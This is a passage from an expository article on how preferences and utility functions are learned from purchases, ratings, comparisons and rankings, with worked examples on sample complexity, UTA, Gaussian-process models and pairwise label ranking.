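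| 3 | (4, 3) | 4 | (1, 0) | Between 1.33 and 2 |
| 4 | (5, 3) | 3 | (0, 1) | Between 1.33 and 1.67 |
| 5 | (1, 1) | 2 | (1, 1) | No change |

The fifth trip is uninformative because she could afford everything. Suppose the prices are (6, 5) and she has 8 to spend. The price ratio is 1.2, which is below 1.33, so the learner can infer that she will buy the first good before the second, and it correctly predicts (1, 0.4). At prices (8, 5) the ratio is 1.6, and the learner has to guess.

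The learner can mispredict only when the price ratio falls in the remaining gap. If price ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 3, the ratio falls there on one trip in nine. After m informative trips, the gap is on average about 2/m of the range, so halving the error takes about twice as many trips.

With n goods there are about n² ratios to learn, and their errors add up. Zadimoghaddam and Roth therefore allow each ratio an error of about δ/n², using δ for both tolerances. A sample of m trips misses a price range of probability δ/n² with probability (1 − δ/n²)ᵐ, which is at most δ/n² once m reaches n² ln(n²/δ)/δ. Their bound is of this order. For ten goods and δ = 0.1, that is about 6,900 trips, ignoring constant factors.

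That is more than necessary, because the ratios are not independent. Ten goods make 45 pairs, but nine ratios determine all the rest. In *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014) reduced the requirement to roughly n/ε and proved that no method can do better. They used a support vector machine, a standard machine learning method, to look for values under which every bundle the buyer chose beats the alternatives by a clear margin. For ten goods with both tolerances at 0.1, their formula gives about 250 trips, again without constants.

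Other types of utility function can be even easier to learn. If someone wants goods only in fixed proportions, such as two wheels to every bicycle frame, a single purchase is enough to learn the proportions. Balcan and colleagues also allow for a buyer who sometimes departs from her utility function. If the best linear function mispredicts a share η of her purchases, a learner with enough data can get its error rate within ε of η. This matters because real buyers are unlikely to have exactly linear utilities, but the learner's error may never fall below η, however many purchases it sees.

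### When the learner sets the prices

A seller can choose informative prices instead of waiting for them. After the fourth trip in the table, the seller could set the price ratio at 1.5, the middle of the remaining gap, and halve the gap whatever the buyer did. Four trips priced this way would shrink it from 0.33 to about 0.02. Randomly drawn prices would mostly fall outside the gap and wouldn't narrow it.

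This is binary search, and it replaces the 1/ε in the bounds with a much smaller term. Balcan and colleagues showed that a learner who chooses both prices and budgets can find a linear utility function exactly, up to scale. The number of trips is at most proportional to the number of goods times the number of binary digits needed to write each value.

*Learning the Valuations of a k-demand Agent* (Zhang and Conitzer, 2020) studies a buyer who wants at most k indivisible items, has no budget limit, and buys the items whose value exceeds their price by the most. With one item whose value is a whole number up to 1,000, about ten posted prices are enough to find that value. With 100 such items and a buyer who wants only one, searching for each value separately would take about 1,000 rounds, but the leading terms of the paper's bound come to about 250.

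The algorithm first finds the value of one reference item and then always offers it at a small discount. If the buyer takes the reference item, every other item must be worth less to her relative to its price, so the upper bounds on their values all fall a little. If she takes another item, the lower bound on that item's value rises a lot. The algorithm sets the other prices near the top of each item's possible range, so both outcomes are about equally informative.

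Setting prices also weakens the link between choice and preference, because a buyer who realises that her purchases determine later prices has a reason to turn down things she wants. Zhang and Conitzer point out that a suitable payment rule at the end, known as VCG pricing, can make honest answers an equilibrium. A shop that simply uses what it learns to charge more has no such protection against buyers hiding their preferences.

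At the opposite extreme, an adversary could choose the prices. Each day, the learner predicts the buyer's purchase and then sees the actual one. *Online Learning and Profit Maximization* gives an algorithm that makes only a bounded number of wrong predictions even in this setting, provided the buyer's utility is linear.

### Recovering a preference from comparisons

Predicting most purchases is a weaker goal than finding the preference behind them. Chambers and colleagues work out, for two models, when a growing list of pairwise choices determines the chooser's whole preference.

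In the exact model, the chooser is offered two alternatives at a time and never picks the one she considers worse. The experimenter selects the pairs. They must eventually include alternatives close to every possible one, and every two alternatives used must eventually be offered together. After each choice, the experimenter picks any preference that fits all the choices so far. If these preferences come from a suitable class, they converge to the same limit whichever ones the experimenter picks. If the chooser's true preference is in the class, it is that limit.

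A suitable class of preferences must be locally strict and closed. Local strictness rules out total indifference and ensures that two different preferences in the class will eventually imply different answers to a question. Because the class is closed, a sequence of its members can't converge to something outside it.

To see why closure matters, suppose the alternatives are the numbers from 0 to 1 and the chooser prefers larger numbers. In a rival theory, 0 is as good as 1, and utility falls steeply between 0 and some tiny number, then rises steadily up to 1. Both preferences are locally strict. If the experimenter never asks about 0, any finite list of answers fits a version of the rival theory whose dip comes before the smallest number in the questions. As the list grows, the dip moves towards 0, and in the limit 0 is exactly as good as every other alternative. The experimenter would never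 find out that 0 is the worst alternative.

Chambers and colleagues show that this problem is general. There are always locally strict preferences that fit every answer and yet converge to total indifference. One way to close the class is to set upper and lower limits on how much utility an extra unit can add, which resembles the limit on jumps that made purchases learnable.

In the model with errors, pairs of alternatives are drawn at random, and the chooser has a better than even chance of picking the alternative she prefers. That chance can differ from pair to pair, and the experimenter doesn't need to know it. The experimenter uses the Kemeny-minimising estimator, which selects the preference in the class that conflicts with the fewest answers. As the number of questions grows, the estimate converges to the true preference.

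For the 90 comparisons, the same rule selects A, B, C among the strict orders. The convergence theorem doesn't apply to three isolated alternatives, but the basic logic still holds if one person gave all the answers independently. Someone who preferred B to A and usually chose what she preferred would have less than a 5% chance of picking A at least 20 times out of 30.

The estimate converges more slowly the more often the chooser makes mistakes. The bound on the number of questions needed is proportional to 1/r², where r measures how much better the true preference fits her answers than any substantially different one. If she errs on 10% of questions, whatever their kind, r is proportional to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If she errs on 40%, r is proportional to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the bound is 16 times as large.

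The assumption about errors is weaker than those in the parametric noise models that most applied work uses, but it can still fail. If the layout of a form leads most people to tick the option they like less, more data will make the experimenter more confident in the wrong preference.

### Which theories of choice are learnable?

The bound on the speed of convergence applies only if the class of preferences is not too flexible. For pairwise choices, flexibility is measured by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest questionnaire for which the theory can explain every possible set of answers. *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories* (Basu and Echenique, 2020) illustrates this with a sceptical journal editor and a theorist who designs an experiment. If the questionnaire is no longer than the VC dimension, the theorist may have picked questions that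 could never have refuted the theory.

The theory that people have a complete and transitive preference has an infinite VC dimension when there are infinitely many alternatives. This is because, if no alternative appears in more than one question, every possible set of answers is consistent with some such preference.

Basu and Echenique calculated the dimension for three theories of how people choose between prospects whose payoffs depend on an uncertain state of the world:

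| Theory | How the chooser values a prospect | VC dimension with 10 states | With 20 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Average payoff under one set of probabilities | 10 | 20 |
| Choquet expected utility | Average payoff under weights that need not add up like probabilities | At least 252 | At least 184,756 |
| Max–min expected utility | Lowest average payoff under several sets of probabilities | Infinite | Infinite |

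A theory is learnable, meaning that some sample size works for every distribution of questions, if and only if its VC dimension is finite. The number of questions needed is on the order of (VC dimension + ln(1/δ))/ε. Ignoring constants, with ε and δ both at 0.1 and ten states, expected utility needs about 120 questions and the Choquet theory needs at least 2,500. With 20 states, the Choquet theory needs well over a million.

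Economists developed the two more flexible theories to explain why many people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown ones, which expected utility can't explain. But that flexibility also lets the theories fit a great deal of behaviour that nobody has observed. Basu and Echenique note that extra restrictions can help. For example, the max–min theory becomes learnable if we limit how many sets of probabilities are needed to describe the chooser's beliefs. The dimensions they give are for payoffs already in units of utility, and would be higher if the learner also had to find out how the chooser values money.

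Even when the VC dimension is infinite, the estimator of Chambers and colleagues can converge to the true preference as the number of observed choices grows. But no sample size fixed in advance is large enough for every preference and every way the questions might arise, which is a serious problem for an experimenter with a finite budget.

### Tests that are right with high probability

Gauthier and colleagues use the same bounds to test theories about a buyer. After enough purchases, any sufficiently smooth demand function that fits the data is probably close to the true one. So they pick one function that fits, measure how far it is from satisfying the theory, and reject the theory if the distance is more than estimation error could explain.

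Suppose the theory is that a buyer with twice the income buys twice as much of everything. At fixed prices, a graph of her purchases against income is then a straight line, so the test measures how much the fitted graph bends. A slight bend could be estimation error, but a large one is evidence against the theory. The fast test of weak separability works the same way.

Their 2026 paper applies the argument to the generalised axiom itself. Bronars measured the axiom's power against people who choose at random, which is only one way of being inconsistent. Gauthier and colleagues instead consider every buyer whose purchases change smoothly with prices and income. Given enough randomly drawn budgets, anything that fits such a buyer's purchases must be close to her true behaviour. If that behaviour is far from maximising any utility function, none will fit, and she will fail the test. They call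 these mainly existence results because using them requires knowing the limit L and the distribution of prices, which analysts rarely know.

Gauthier and colleagues also simulated 500 buyers of four goods whose choices departed from utility maximisation by a controlled amount, and found the smallest number of purchases needed to detect at least 90% of them. Small departures took many purchases to detect with the generalised axiom, but few with a test of expected utility. They suggest this may partly explain why people in experiments often pass the axiom and often fail tests of expected utility. The 22.8% of the Dutch panel who never violated the axiom in 25 rounds may therefore include some whose choices no utility function could have explained if the experiment had run longer.

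## How is a utility function learned from ratings and comparisons?

Ratings and comparisons usually come without prices, so a learner can't use a budget to infer what the chooser turned down. A rating is direct feedback on utility because it grades a single alternative. A comparison is indirect feedback because a preference for x over y implies that u(x) > u(y) but doesn't give a value for either.

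### Ratings and the scale behind them

The simplest way to learn from ratings is regression. The learner describes each alternative by its features, such as a film's genre and decade, and looks for a function of those features whose values are close to the grades. This treats the grades as numbers. Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz give the example of a scale from 1 for "very bad" to 5 for "excellent". Regression on that scale assumes that the step from very bad to bad is as large as the step from good to excellent, which the words don't imply.

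Ordinal regression uses only the order of the grades. It assumes that the rater has thresholds on her utility scale and grades a film by which thresholds its utility falls between. The learner estimates the thresholds together with the utility function. If the thresholds are at 0, 1 and 3, two films with utilities of 0.9 and 1.1 get different grades although they are almost equally good, while films with utilities of 1.1 and 2.9 get the same grade.

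Both methods need a grade to mean the same thing for every item and, if the learner pools people's ratings, for every person. Suppose Ann would give film X a 4 and film Y a 5, and Ben, who is stricter, would give them a 2 and a 3. They agree that Y is better. But if Ann sees only X and Ben sees only Y, X gets a 4 and Y gets a 3, so X appears better. Estimating separate thresholds for each person fixes this if everyone rates enough films, but it doesn't help if Ann becomes more generous after a run of bad films.

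A common remedy is to turn each person's ratings into comparisons, counting X as preferred to Y if the same person gave X the higher grade. This removes the assumption that Ann's 4 means the same as Ben's. But comparisons leave out the absolute level of the ratings, so they may show that Ann prefers Y to X, but not whether she would want to watch either.

Which predictions are better depends on whether success means estimating ratings accurately or ordering items correctly. Suppose a user would rate two films 4 and 3. Predictions of 3.4 and 3.6 are each off by only 0.6 but put the films in the wrong order, while predictions of 2 and 1 get the order right even though each is off by 2. A shop that only wants to sort its catalogue should prefer the second pair.

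### Comparisons as inequalities with a margin

Here are four jackets, with scores from 1 to 5 for warmth and looks:

| Jacket | Warmth | Looks |
|---|---|---|
| Parka | 4 | 1 |
| Raincoat | 2 | 2 |
| Blazer | 1 | 4 |
| Fleece | 2 | 1 |

Suppose a shopper's utility is linear, w₁ × warmth + w₂ × looks, and the learner wants to find the weights. She prefers the parka to the raincoat, so 4w₁ + w₂ > 2w₁ + 2w₂, or 2w₁ − w₂ > 0. She prefers the blazer to the fleece, so −w₁ + 3w₂ > 0. Any positive weights with w₁/w₂ between 0.5 and 3 satisfy both inequalities.

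Domshlak and Joachims (2005) pick one solution in *Unstructuring User Preferences* by requiring the preferred alternative to win each comparison by a margin of at least 1, then choosing the weights with the smallest sum of squares that achieve this. The value 1 only sets the unit of utility, but without a margin the learner could keep shrinking the weights towards zero. For the jackets, this gives w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = 0.6. The parka then scores 3.8, the blazer 3.2, the raincoat 2.8 and the fleece 2.2, so each preferred jacket wins its comparison by exactly 1.

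These weights predict that she would choose the parka over the blazer. But weights of 1 and 1.5 also fit both of her answers, and they give the blazer a score of 7 and the parka 5.5, so the prediction comes from the rule for choosing among solutions. Domshlak and Joachims justify that rule as a prior belief. If the learner assumes the weights follow a bell curve around zero, the smallest weights that satisfy the constraints are the most probable.

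When answers conflict, no weights satisfy every inequality. The usual fix is a soft margin, which lets a comparison fall short of its margin but adds a penalty proportional to the shortfall. We can apply this to the 90 comparisons of A, B and C by giving each alternative its own utility. If the penalties are weighted much more heavily than keeping the utilities small, the best solution has gaps of exactly 1 between A and B and between B and C. The gap between A and B would still be 1 if A had won 29 of their 30 comparisons instead of 20, so this method recovers the order but discards most of the information in the frequencies.

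A linear utility function also assumes that looks are worth as much on a thin jacket as on a warm one. Domshlak and Joachims avoid this assumption by giving every combination of attribute values its own weight. Ten yes-or-no attributes have 59,048 such combinations. A linear function with these weights can represent any preference order, because each complete description has its own weight and can therefore have any utility. A function called a kernel keeps the calculation fast by computing how similar two alternatives are without listing the combinations. The method also accepts general statements such as "I prefer compact cars to SUVs" by turning each into one or more inequalities.

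They tested it on film ratings on a six-point scale, using 500 ratings from each of the 45 most active users. The collection contained no general statements, so they ran a decision-tree program on pairs of rated films and used the resulting rules as statements. One rule was that the user preferred thrillers from the 1980s to non-classic horror films. The learned utility functions put about 27% of film pairs in the wrong order, compared with 50% for guessing. The rules themselves got 24% wrong, so forcing them into a single consistent order reduced accuracy only slightly. Learning from comparisons of individual films gave worse results than learning from rules. Rules may not have this advantage with real users, because the program derived each rule from many ratings, and people describing their own taste might be less accurate.

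### Fitting an additive value function

Researchers who help organisations make decisions often have only a short ranking to work from. Siskos and Jacquet-Lagrèze (1982), in *Assessing a set of additive utility functions for multicriteria decision-making*, proposed the UTA method for this situation (the name stands for *utilités additives*). A decision maker ranks a few reference alternatives, and the method looks for a utility function of the form

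U(a) = u₁(a₁) + u₂(a₂) + … + uₙ(aₙ),

where aⱼ is the alternative's score on criterion j. Each uⱼ is a chain of straight segments that never slopes downwards. The unknowns are its values at the points where the segments meet. An alternative with the worst score on every criterion has a utility of 0, and one with the best score on every criterion has a utility of 1.

In UTA, if a ranks above b, then U(a) must exceed U(b) by at least a small amount. If they tie, their utilities must be equal. UTA adds an error term to each alternative's utility and minimises the total error. All the constraints are linear in the unknowns, so this is a linear programme. A later version, UTASTAR, uses two error terms for each alternative, one for overestimates and one for underestimates. *Improving preference disaggregation in multicriteria decision making* (2023) describes UTASTAR as an improvement on the original.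 UTA's inventors called it an ordinal regression method, although it starts from a ranking and not from grades.

Suppose the jacket shopper ranks an all-rounder with scores of (3, 3) first, the warmest but ugliest jacket (5, 1) second, and the smartest but thinnest (1, 5) third. No linear utility function can produce this ranking, because the all-rounder's utility would always be the average of the other two. UTA can, if each uⱼ may bend at a score of 3. With a required gap of 0.1, one solution is:

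| Score | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of warmth | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Value of looks | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The three jackets then have utilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the total error is zero. If we require the segments to form straight lines, the smallest possible total error is 0.15.

Another solution gives a score of 3 a value of 0.35 for warmth and 0.4 for looks and leaves the rest unchanged. It also reproduces the ranking, with utilities of 0.75, 0.6 and 0.4. But the two solutions rank a jacket with scores of (3, 1) and one with (1, 3) differently. This is why the 1982 title refers to a *set* of utility functions. *Best-Worst Disaggregation* (2024) takes zero error to mean that the fitted functions can reflect the expert's preferences. This is true for the reference alternatives, but with so few of them, zero error is weak evidence about any others.

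An error above zero means the inequalities contradict each other. In that case, *Using a Segmenting Description approach in Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding* (2019) notes, no additive function of the permitted shape ranks the alternatives as the decision maker did. She may have made a mistake, there may be too few segments, or her preference may not be additive. Additivity requires what *UTA-poly and UTA-splines* (2016) calls preferential independence, which means roughly that her ranking of alternatives on some criteria doesn't depend on their scores on the rest. A shopper who cares about looks only when a jacket is warm violates this condition.

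### Gaussian processes: one prior, several choosers

The margin method and a single run of UTA each return one utility function, even when many fit the answers. In 2005 Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed a Bayesian alternative that keeps the whole range of plausible functions. The tutorial by Benavoli and Azzimonti develops it into a family of nine models. The learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over utility functions before any answers come in. The likelihood is the probability of the answers under each function. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior, the distribution updated on the answers.

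The prior is a Gaussian process, which means that the utilities of any finite list of alternatives are jointly normally distributed. A kernel sets how strongly each pair of utilities is correlated. In the tutorial's main example, a fictional person named Alice has preferences about the temperature of her home, and the correlation between u(x) and u(y) is exp(−(x − y)²/4.5), where x and y are in degrees Celsius. The correlation is 0.80 for temperatures one degree apart, 0.41 for two degrees and almost nothing for five. So the prior assumes that Alice feels similarly about similar temperatures, but it doesn't assume that her utility is linear or has a single peak. Her true utility has three peaks, one each for exercising, working and relaxing.

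Alice answers 19 questions about pairs of whole-degree temperatures from 10 to 25. The simplest model assumes that she always picks the temperature with the higher utility. The likelihood is then 1 for utility functions that agree with all 19 answers and 0 for the rest, so the posterior is the prior restricted to the functions that agree. None of the 19 questions involved 18 degrees, and the model still assigns substantial probability both to her preferring 20 to 18 and to her preferring 18 to 20. After 40 answers, it assigns a probability close to 1 that she prefers 20, which is correct, although she never compared the two directly.

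Benavoli and Azzimonti then keep the same type of prior but change the model of how Alice chooses. In one version, which goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce, Alice notices a difference only if the utilities differ by more than a threshold δ, called the just noticeable difference. Otherwise, she reports that she can't tell. This version fits the drinker who couldn't distinguish neighbouring cups of coffee but preferred the first to the last. In another version, Alice has to pick an option even when she can hardly tell the two apart, and she sometimes picks the wrong one. The table shows the results for the same 19 questions. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero, and σ controls how often she errs.

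| Assumption about Alice | Probability that she picks x over y | 19 or 15 degrees? | 19 or 21 degrees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the better one | 1 if u(x) > u(y), otherwise 0 | 19 | 19 |
| Can't discern gaps of δ = 0.025 or less | 1 if u(x) > u(y) + δ, otherwise 0 | Can't tell | Can't tell |
| Must answer, and errs with σ = 0.05 | Φ((u(x) − u(y))/σ) | 15 | 21 |

Her other 17 answers are the same in all three versions.

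The likelihood also determines what the size of a utility gap means. If Alice always picks the better temperature, her answers reveal only an order, and the scale of the utility function is arbitrary. With a just noticeable difference, the learner can measure gaps in multiples of δ. If she makes errors, it can measure gaps by how often she picks the worse temperature. So comparisons can supply the cardinal information that earlier required lotteries, but only if the assumption about errors is right. If Alice answers carelessly late at night, the learner will underestimate the utility gaps between the temperatures she compared then.

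If one person with fixed utilities gave all 90 answers, the first two likelihoods are zero, because A and B each beat the other at least once. The error model, known as probit and also derivable from random noise in the utilities, fits the data well. Without a prior, the best fit puts A about 0.43σ above B, and B about 0.43σ above C. It predicts 20 wins in 30 for A over B and for B over C, and 24.1 for A over C, close to the observed 24. Because the model fits three frequencies by adjusting only two utility gaps, the result is a small check on the formula, but it doesn't show whether one person or 90 gave the answers.

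A Gaussian process prior gives zero probability to two different alternatives having exactly equal utilities. It therefore rules out total indifference, as the assumption that more is better does in models of purchases.

The error model in the table assumes that errors in different answers are independent. Benavoli and Azzimonti test a case where they aren't by simulating 80 comparisons in which a draught changes how each temperature feels, by the same amount every time that temperature comes up. A model with independent errors wrongly attributes the draught's effect to Alice's taste and greatly understates the uncertainty in the result. A model that gives each temperature a single error, shared across all its comparisons, recovers her utility much better.

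Chu and Ghahramani used the probit likelihood and approximated the posterior with a symmetric bell curve. Benavoli and others later found that the exact posterior is skewed and can be sampled efficiently, so the approximation is no longer necessary. Computing time is still a limit because, in the basic method, it grows with the cube of the number of data points.

### Linear and flexible utilities on real journeys

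Benavoli and Azzimonti also compare models on real choices between train, plane, bus and car for trips between Montreal and Toronto. They use 679 journeys that started or ended in a large city, all by travellers with the same recorded income level. The features are cost, time in the vehicle, time outside it, and how often the service runs. They train each model on 70% of the journeys and test it on the other 30%, using ten random splits.

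A linear utility function with probit errors predicts 84% of the test choices correctly. Replacing the linear kernel with a nonlinear one raises this to 90%. Both models use the same likelihood, so the six-point gain comes from no longer assuming linearity. A third model, which uses the whole menu instead of pairs, also scores 90%. Benavoli and Azzimonti expected no difference between the menu and pairwise models because every traveller picked exactly one mode.

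The tutorial doesn't report how often one would be right by always predicting the most popular mode, so it is hard to judge how good 84% is. All these figures also rest on two assumptions. The pairwise models treat each choice as three independent comparisons, as if someone who drove had chosen the car over the train, the bus and the plane on three separate occasions. The journeys also come from many travellers, so the fitted utility describes a group and may not match anyone in it. In a separate test on three other income groups, accuracy was 86% when the groups shared one scale for utility and 88% when each had its own. The tutorial interprets this as a sign that people with different incomes may differ in how close two options must be before they confuse them.

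### Choosing the next question

Active learning chooses the next question to reduce the learner's remaining uncertainty. It is called Bayesian elicitation when a posterior represents that uncertainty. After the shopper's two answers about jackets, w₁/w₂ lies between 0.5 and 3. Asking whether she prefers the parka or the fleece would not narrow this range, because the parka is warmer and looks no worse. Asking about the parka and the blazer would narrow it to between 1 and 3 if she chose the parka, or to between 0.5 and 1 if she chose the blazer.

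When a chooser makes mistakes, her answer can be hard to predict without being informative. In 2011 Neil Houlsby and colleagues proposed asking the question for which the plausible utility functions give the most confident conflicting predictions. Suppose the learner thinks it equally likely that she cares more about warmth or more about looks. If she would take the parka with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, her answer provides about 0.53 bits of information on average. If she instead tosses a coin to choose between two nearly identical jackets, her answer is just as hard to predict but provides 0 bits.

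Some methods look only for the best alternative. They skip questions that would settle the order of two poor ones, which saves time but leaves much of the utility function unknown.

Choosing each question based on earlier answers relies more heavily on honest and stable answers than fixing the questions in advance does. If the method treats every answer as correct, a single wrong answer permanently rules out the true utility function. Someone who errs on 10% of questions has only a 59% chance of answering five without a mistake. A likelihood that allows for errors only makes the true function less probable after a wrong answer, so later answers can raise its probability again.

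Even then, as the learner settles the easy comparisons, the remaining uncertainty is increasingly about pairs with similar utilities. People make the most mistakes on those pairs, and the order of the features in a description can change their answers, as it did for the weekend packages in Paris. Allowing "can't tell" as an answer helps because it shows that the gap is small instead of forcing a guess. A respondent who wants to influence the outcome is harder to deal with, because one false answer early on changes both the estimate and the choice of later questions.

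Adaptive questions also make simple win counts misleading. A jacket that does well early will face stronger rivals later and lose more often. The posterior corrects for this as long as the likelihood correctly describes how she responds and the learner picks each question using only her earlier answers.

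## How is a ranking learned, and must a utility lie behind it?

A search engine has to put pages in order, but it doesn't need to measure how much better the first page is than the second. One way to learn such an order is to estimate a utility for every page and sort by it. Another is to learn, for any two pages, which should rank higher. This second method doesn't require a utility function to exist.

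### Three ranking problems

Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz distinguish three tasks:

| Task | Example | Training data | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object ranking | Pages that match a search | Comparisons between pages described by their features | An order for any new set of pages |
| Label ranking | A fixed list of holiday apartments | Customers' features and some of their comparisons | An order of the same apartments for a new customer |
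| Instance ranking | Papers submitted to a conference | Papers graded from "reject" to "accept" | An order that puts papers with higher grades first |

According to the encyclopedia entry *Learning from preferences*, object ranking orders varying sets of alternatives under one fixed preference, while label ranking orders a fixed set under varying preferences. Object ranking therefore assumes that everyone who supplied comparisons has the same preference. Label ranking allows people's preferences to differ, but only in ways that their recorded features can predict.

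Instance ranking uses the same data as ordinal regression but counts errors differently. Suppose a program scores five good papers and five bad ones, and accepts all the good papers and one bad one. It has made one classification error, whatever the order of the six accepted papers. If the accepted bad paper scored just below the good ones, all 25 pairs of a good and a bad paper are in the right order. If it scored highest, five pairs are wrong, and the share of correctly ordered pairs is 80%. With two grades, this share equals the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a standard measure.

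There are also three ways to train a program that ranks by scores. Pointwise training fits each item's grade separately, as regression on ratings does. Pairwise training penalises pairs that come out in the wrong order. Listwise training adjusts all the scores in a list together to improve a measure of the complete order. Pairwise training is closer to the real goal than pointwise training, but a list of 1,000 items contains 499,500 pairs. Listwise training is closer still, but most measures of a complete order change only when two items swap places, so training usually has to use a smooth approximation.

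### The best order depends on the measure

Kendall's distance is the number of pairs that two rankings order differently. If one ranking of five documents is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another is 3, 2, 1, 4, 5, they disagree on three of the ten pairs, so the distance is 3. Kendall's tau rescales this to run from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. Here tau is 1 − 2 × 3/10 = 0.4.

A swap at the top of a list adds as much to Kendall's distance as a swap at the bottom, although few people look past the first ten search results. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) gives the top more weight. It divides each item's relevance grade by log₂(1 + position), adds up the results, and divides the sum by the highest sum any order could reach. If only one page is relevant, the score is 1 when that page comes first, 0.63 when it comes second and 0.5 when it comes third.

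Suppose people who search for "jaguar" have these preferences:

| Share of users | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Car maker | Animal | Zoo |
| 35% | Animal | Zoo | Car maker |
| 25% | Zoo | Animal | Car maker |

The search engine can't distinguish these users, so it has to show everyone the same order. The order animal, zoo, car maker has the lowest average Kendall distance, 1.05 pairs, because 60% of users put the car maker last. But if success means having the user's first choice near the top, the best order is car maker, animal, zoo, with an average NDCG of 0.75 compared with 0.71 for the other order. Even a learner with perfect information about the users' preferences therefore needs a measure of success to choose a ranking.

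### Predicting the winner of each pair

A preference function takes two alternatives, x and y, and predicts which one the chooser prefers. Learning it is a classification problem, in which each comparison is a training example and the chosen alternative is the correct answer. Utility models are a special case, in which the prediction depends on the sign of the difference in utility, u(x) − u(y).

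Other two-argument functions cannot be derived from a utility function. The traveller who compared three hotels on price, comfort and location preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. A two-argument function can record that cycle, which no utility function can do.

A learner that assumes only a preference relation, and not a utility function, has to discover transitivity from the data, even if the chooser's preferences are transitive. Benavoli and Azzimonti warn that this takes a substantial amount of data. Such a learner may need to see A and C compared, while one that assumes a utility function can infer A ≻ C from A ≻ B and B ≻ C.

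Ranking by pairwise comparison applies this approach to label ranking. Hüllermeier, Fürnkranz and colleagues, in *Label Ranking by Learning Pairwise Preferences* (2008), describe it as follows:

1. Set up a separate classifier for every pair of labels. With m labels there are m(m − 1)/2 of them.
2. Train each classifier on the people whose preference between its two labels is known, and ignore everyone else.
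3. For a new person, compute from each classifier the probability that the first label beats the second.
4. Give each label a score equal to the sum of its probabilities of beating the others, and sort the labels by score.

We can turn their toy data into a survey of seven travellers, with the train, the bus and the car as the labels:

| Traveller | Long trip? | In a hurry? | Alone? | Known preferences |
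|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Train over bus, bus over car |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Train over bus, car over bus |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Bus over train |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | Bus over train, train over car |
| 5 | No | No | No | Car over train |
| 6 | No | Yes | No | Car over bus, car over train |
| 7 | No | Yes | Yes | Train over car |

Three simple rules fit all eleven answers. Travellers prefer the train to the bus if they are in a hurry, and the bus to the train otherwise. They prefer the bus to the car if they are alone, and the train to the car if the trip is long or they are alone. For someone making a short trip alone and in no hurry, the rules predict bus over train, bus over car and train over car, so the ranking is bus, train, car.

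But for traveller 4 the same rules predict bus over train, train over car, and car over bus. Her own two answers were consistent, and nobody asked her to compare the bus with the car. The cycle appears because the rule for that pair comes entirely from other travellers' answers, so an intransitive prediction is not evidence that a person's own preferences are intransitive.

### Turning pair predictions into an order

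If each rule casts one vote, traveller 4's three options tie with one vote each. Probabilities can break the tie. Suppose the classifiers give the bus a 0.9 chance of beating the train, the train a 0.8 chance of beating the car, and the car a 0.6 chance of beating the bus. The bus then scores 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3, the train 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 and the car 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The predicted order is bus, train, car.

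Those three probabilities can't all be right if each traveller has a ranking. If 90% of similar travellers rank the bus above the train and 80% rank the train above the car, at least 70% must do both and therefore rank the bus above the car. The classifiers' estimate is only 40%. Hüllermeier and colleagues prove that, in general, the probability of x beating z is at least the probability of x beating y plus the probability of y beating z, minus 1. They concede that training the classifiers separately ignores this constraint, but say violations have not been very common in their experience.

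If the pair probabilities are correct, voting minimises the expected sum of squared differences between each label's predicted and true positions, which is the same as maximising the expected Spearman rank correlation. When the probabilities are shares of voters, the procedure is the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an alternative one point for every rival a voter ranks below it.

Voting can fail to minimise Kendall's distance. Suppose 60% of travellers rank the options train, bus, car, and the other 40% rank them bus, car, train. Most travellers prefer the train to each of the other options, but the bus wins the vote by 1.4 to 1.2 because everyone prefers it to the car. The resulting order, bus, train, car, disagrees with a traveller's ranking on 1 pair on average, while train, bus, car disagrees on only 0.8. To minimise Kendall's distance, a learner can keep the same classifiers and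 replace only the final voting step.

A learned relation can leave some pairs of alternatives unranked, whereas a utility function puts every pair in order or ties them. For example, the learner could predict a preference only when one alternative wins at least 70% of the time. In the 90 comparisons of A, B and C, A beat C 80% of the time, while A beat B and B beat C only 67% of the time. The learner would therefore predict that A is better than C but would not rank B against either. Leaving pairs unranked is useful if a wrong recommendation has serious consequences, but a website that has to display a list still needs a complete order.

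Hüllermeier and colleagues compared ranking by pairwise comparison with methods that learn a linear utility function for each label. On ten data sets, the pairwise method was about as accurate as the best of these, an online version of constraint classification. On the five data sets about gene activity, the two methods' average values of Kendall's tau differed by at most 0.006. The pairwise method was much faster to train, taking about 11 seconds on the largest problem, which had 11 labels, compared with nearly six minutes for online constraint classification. Its accuracy fell somewhat faster when the researchers removed part of the training data, and they suggest this is because it is more flexible.

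Half of those data sets rank times by how active a gene was, and the others rank categories by the probabilities that another program assigned to them. None contains anyone's preferences. The correct rankings all came from sorting numbers, so the experiment couldn't show whether a learner gains anything by allowing for people whose preferences no utility function represents.

A learner can also make the problem easier by assuming that the ranking has a certain structure. Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz consider objects with four yes-or-no attributes. There are 16 such objects and about 21 trillion ways to rank them, but only 384 of those rankings are lexicographic, with less important attributes used only to break ties. A learner that assumes the ranking is one of these 384 needs few comparisons, but it will be wrong about anyone who prefers red wine with meat and white wine with fish, because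 their preferred colour depends on the dish.

### The Kemeny ranking and the Mallows model

The Kemeny ranking is the order that conflicts with the fewest comparisons. For the 90 comparisons that is A, B, C, and the next-best orders conflict with ten more:

| Order | Conflicts over A and B | Conflicts over B and C | Conflicts over A and C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 10 | 6 | 26 |
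| A, C, B | 10 | 20 | 6 | 36 |
| B, A, C | 20 | 10 | 6 | 36 |
| B, C, A | 20 | 10 | 24 | 54 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 20 | 24 | 54 |
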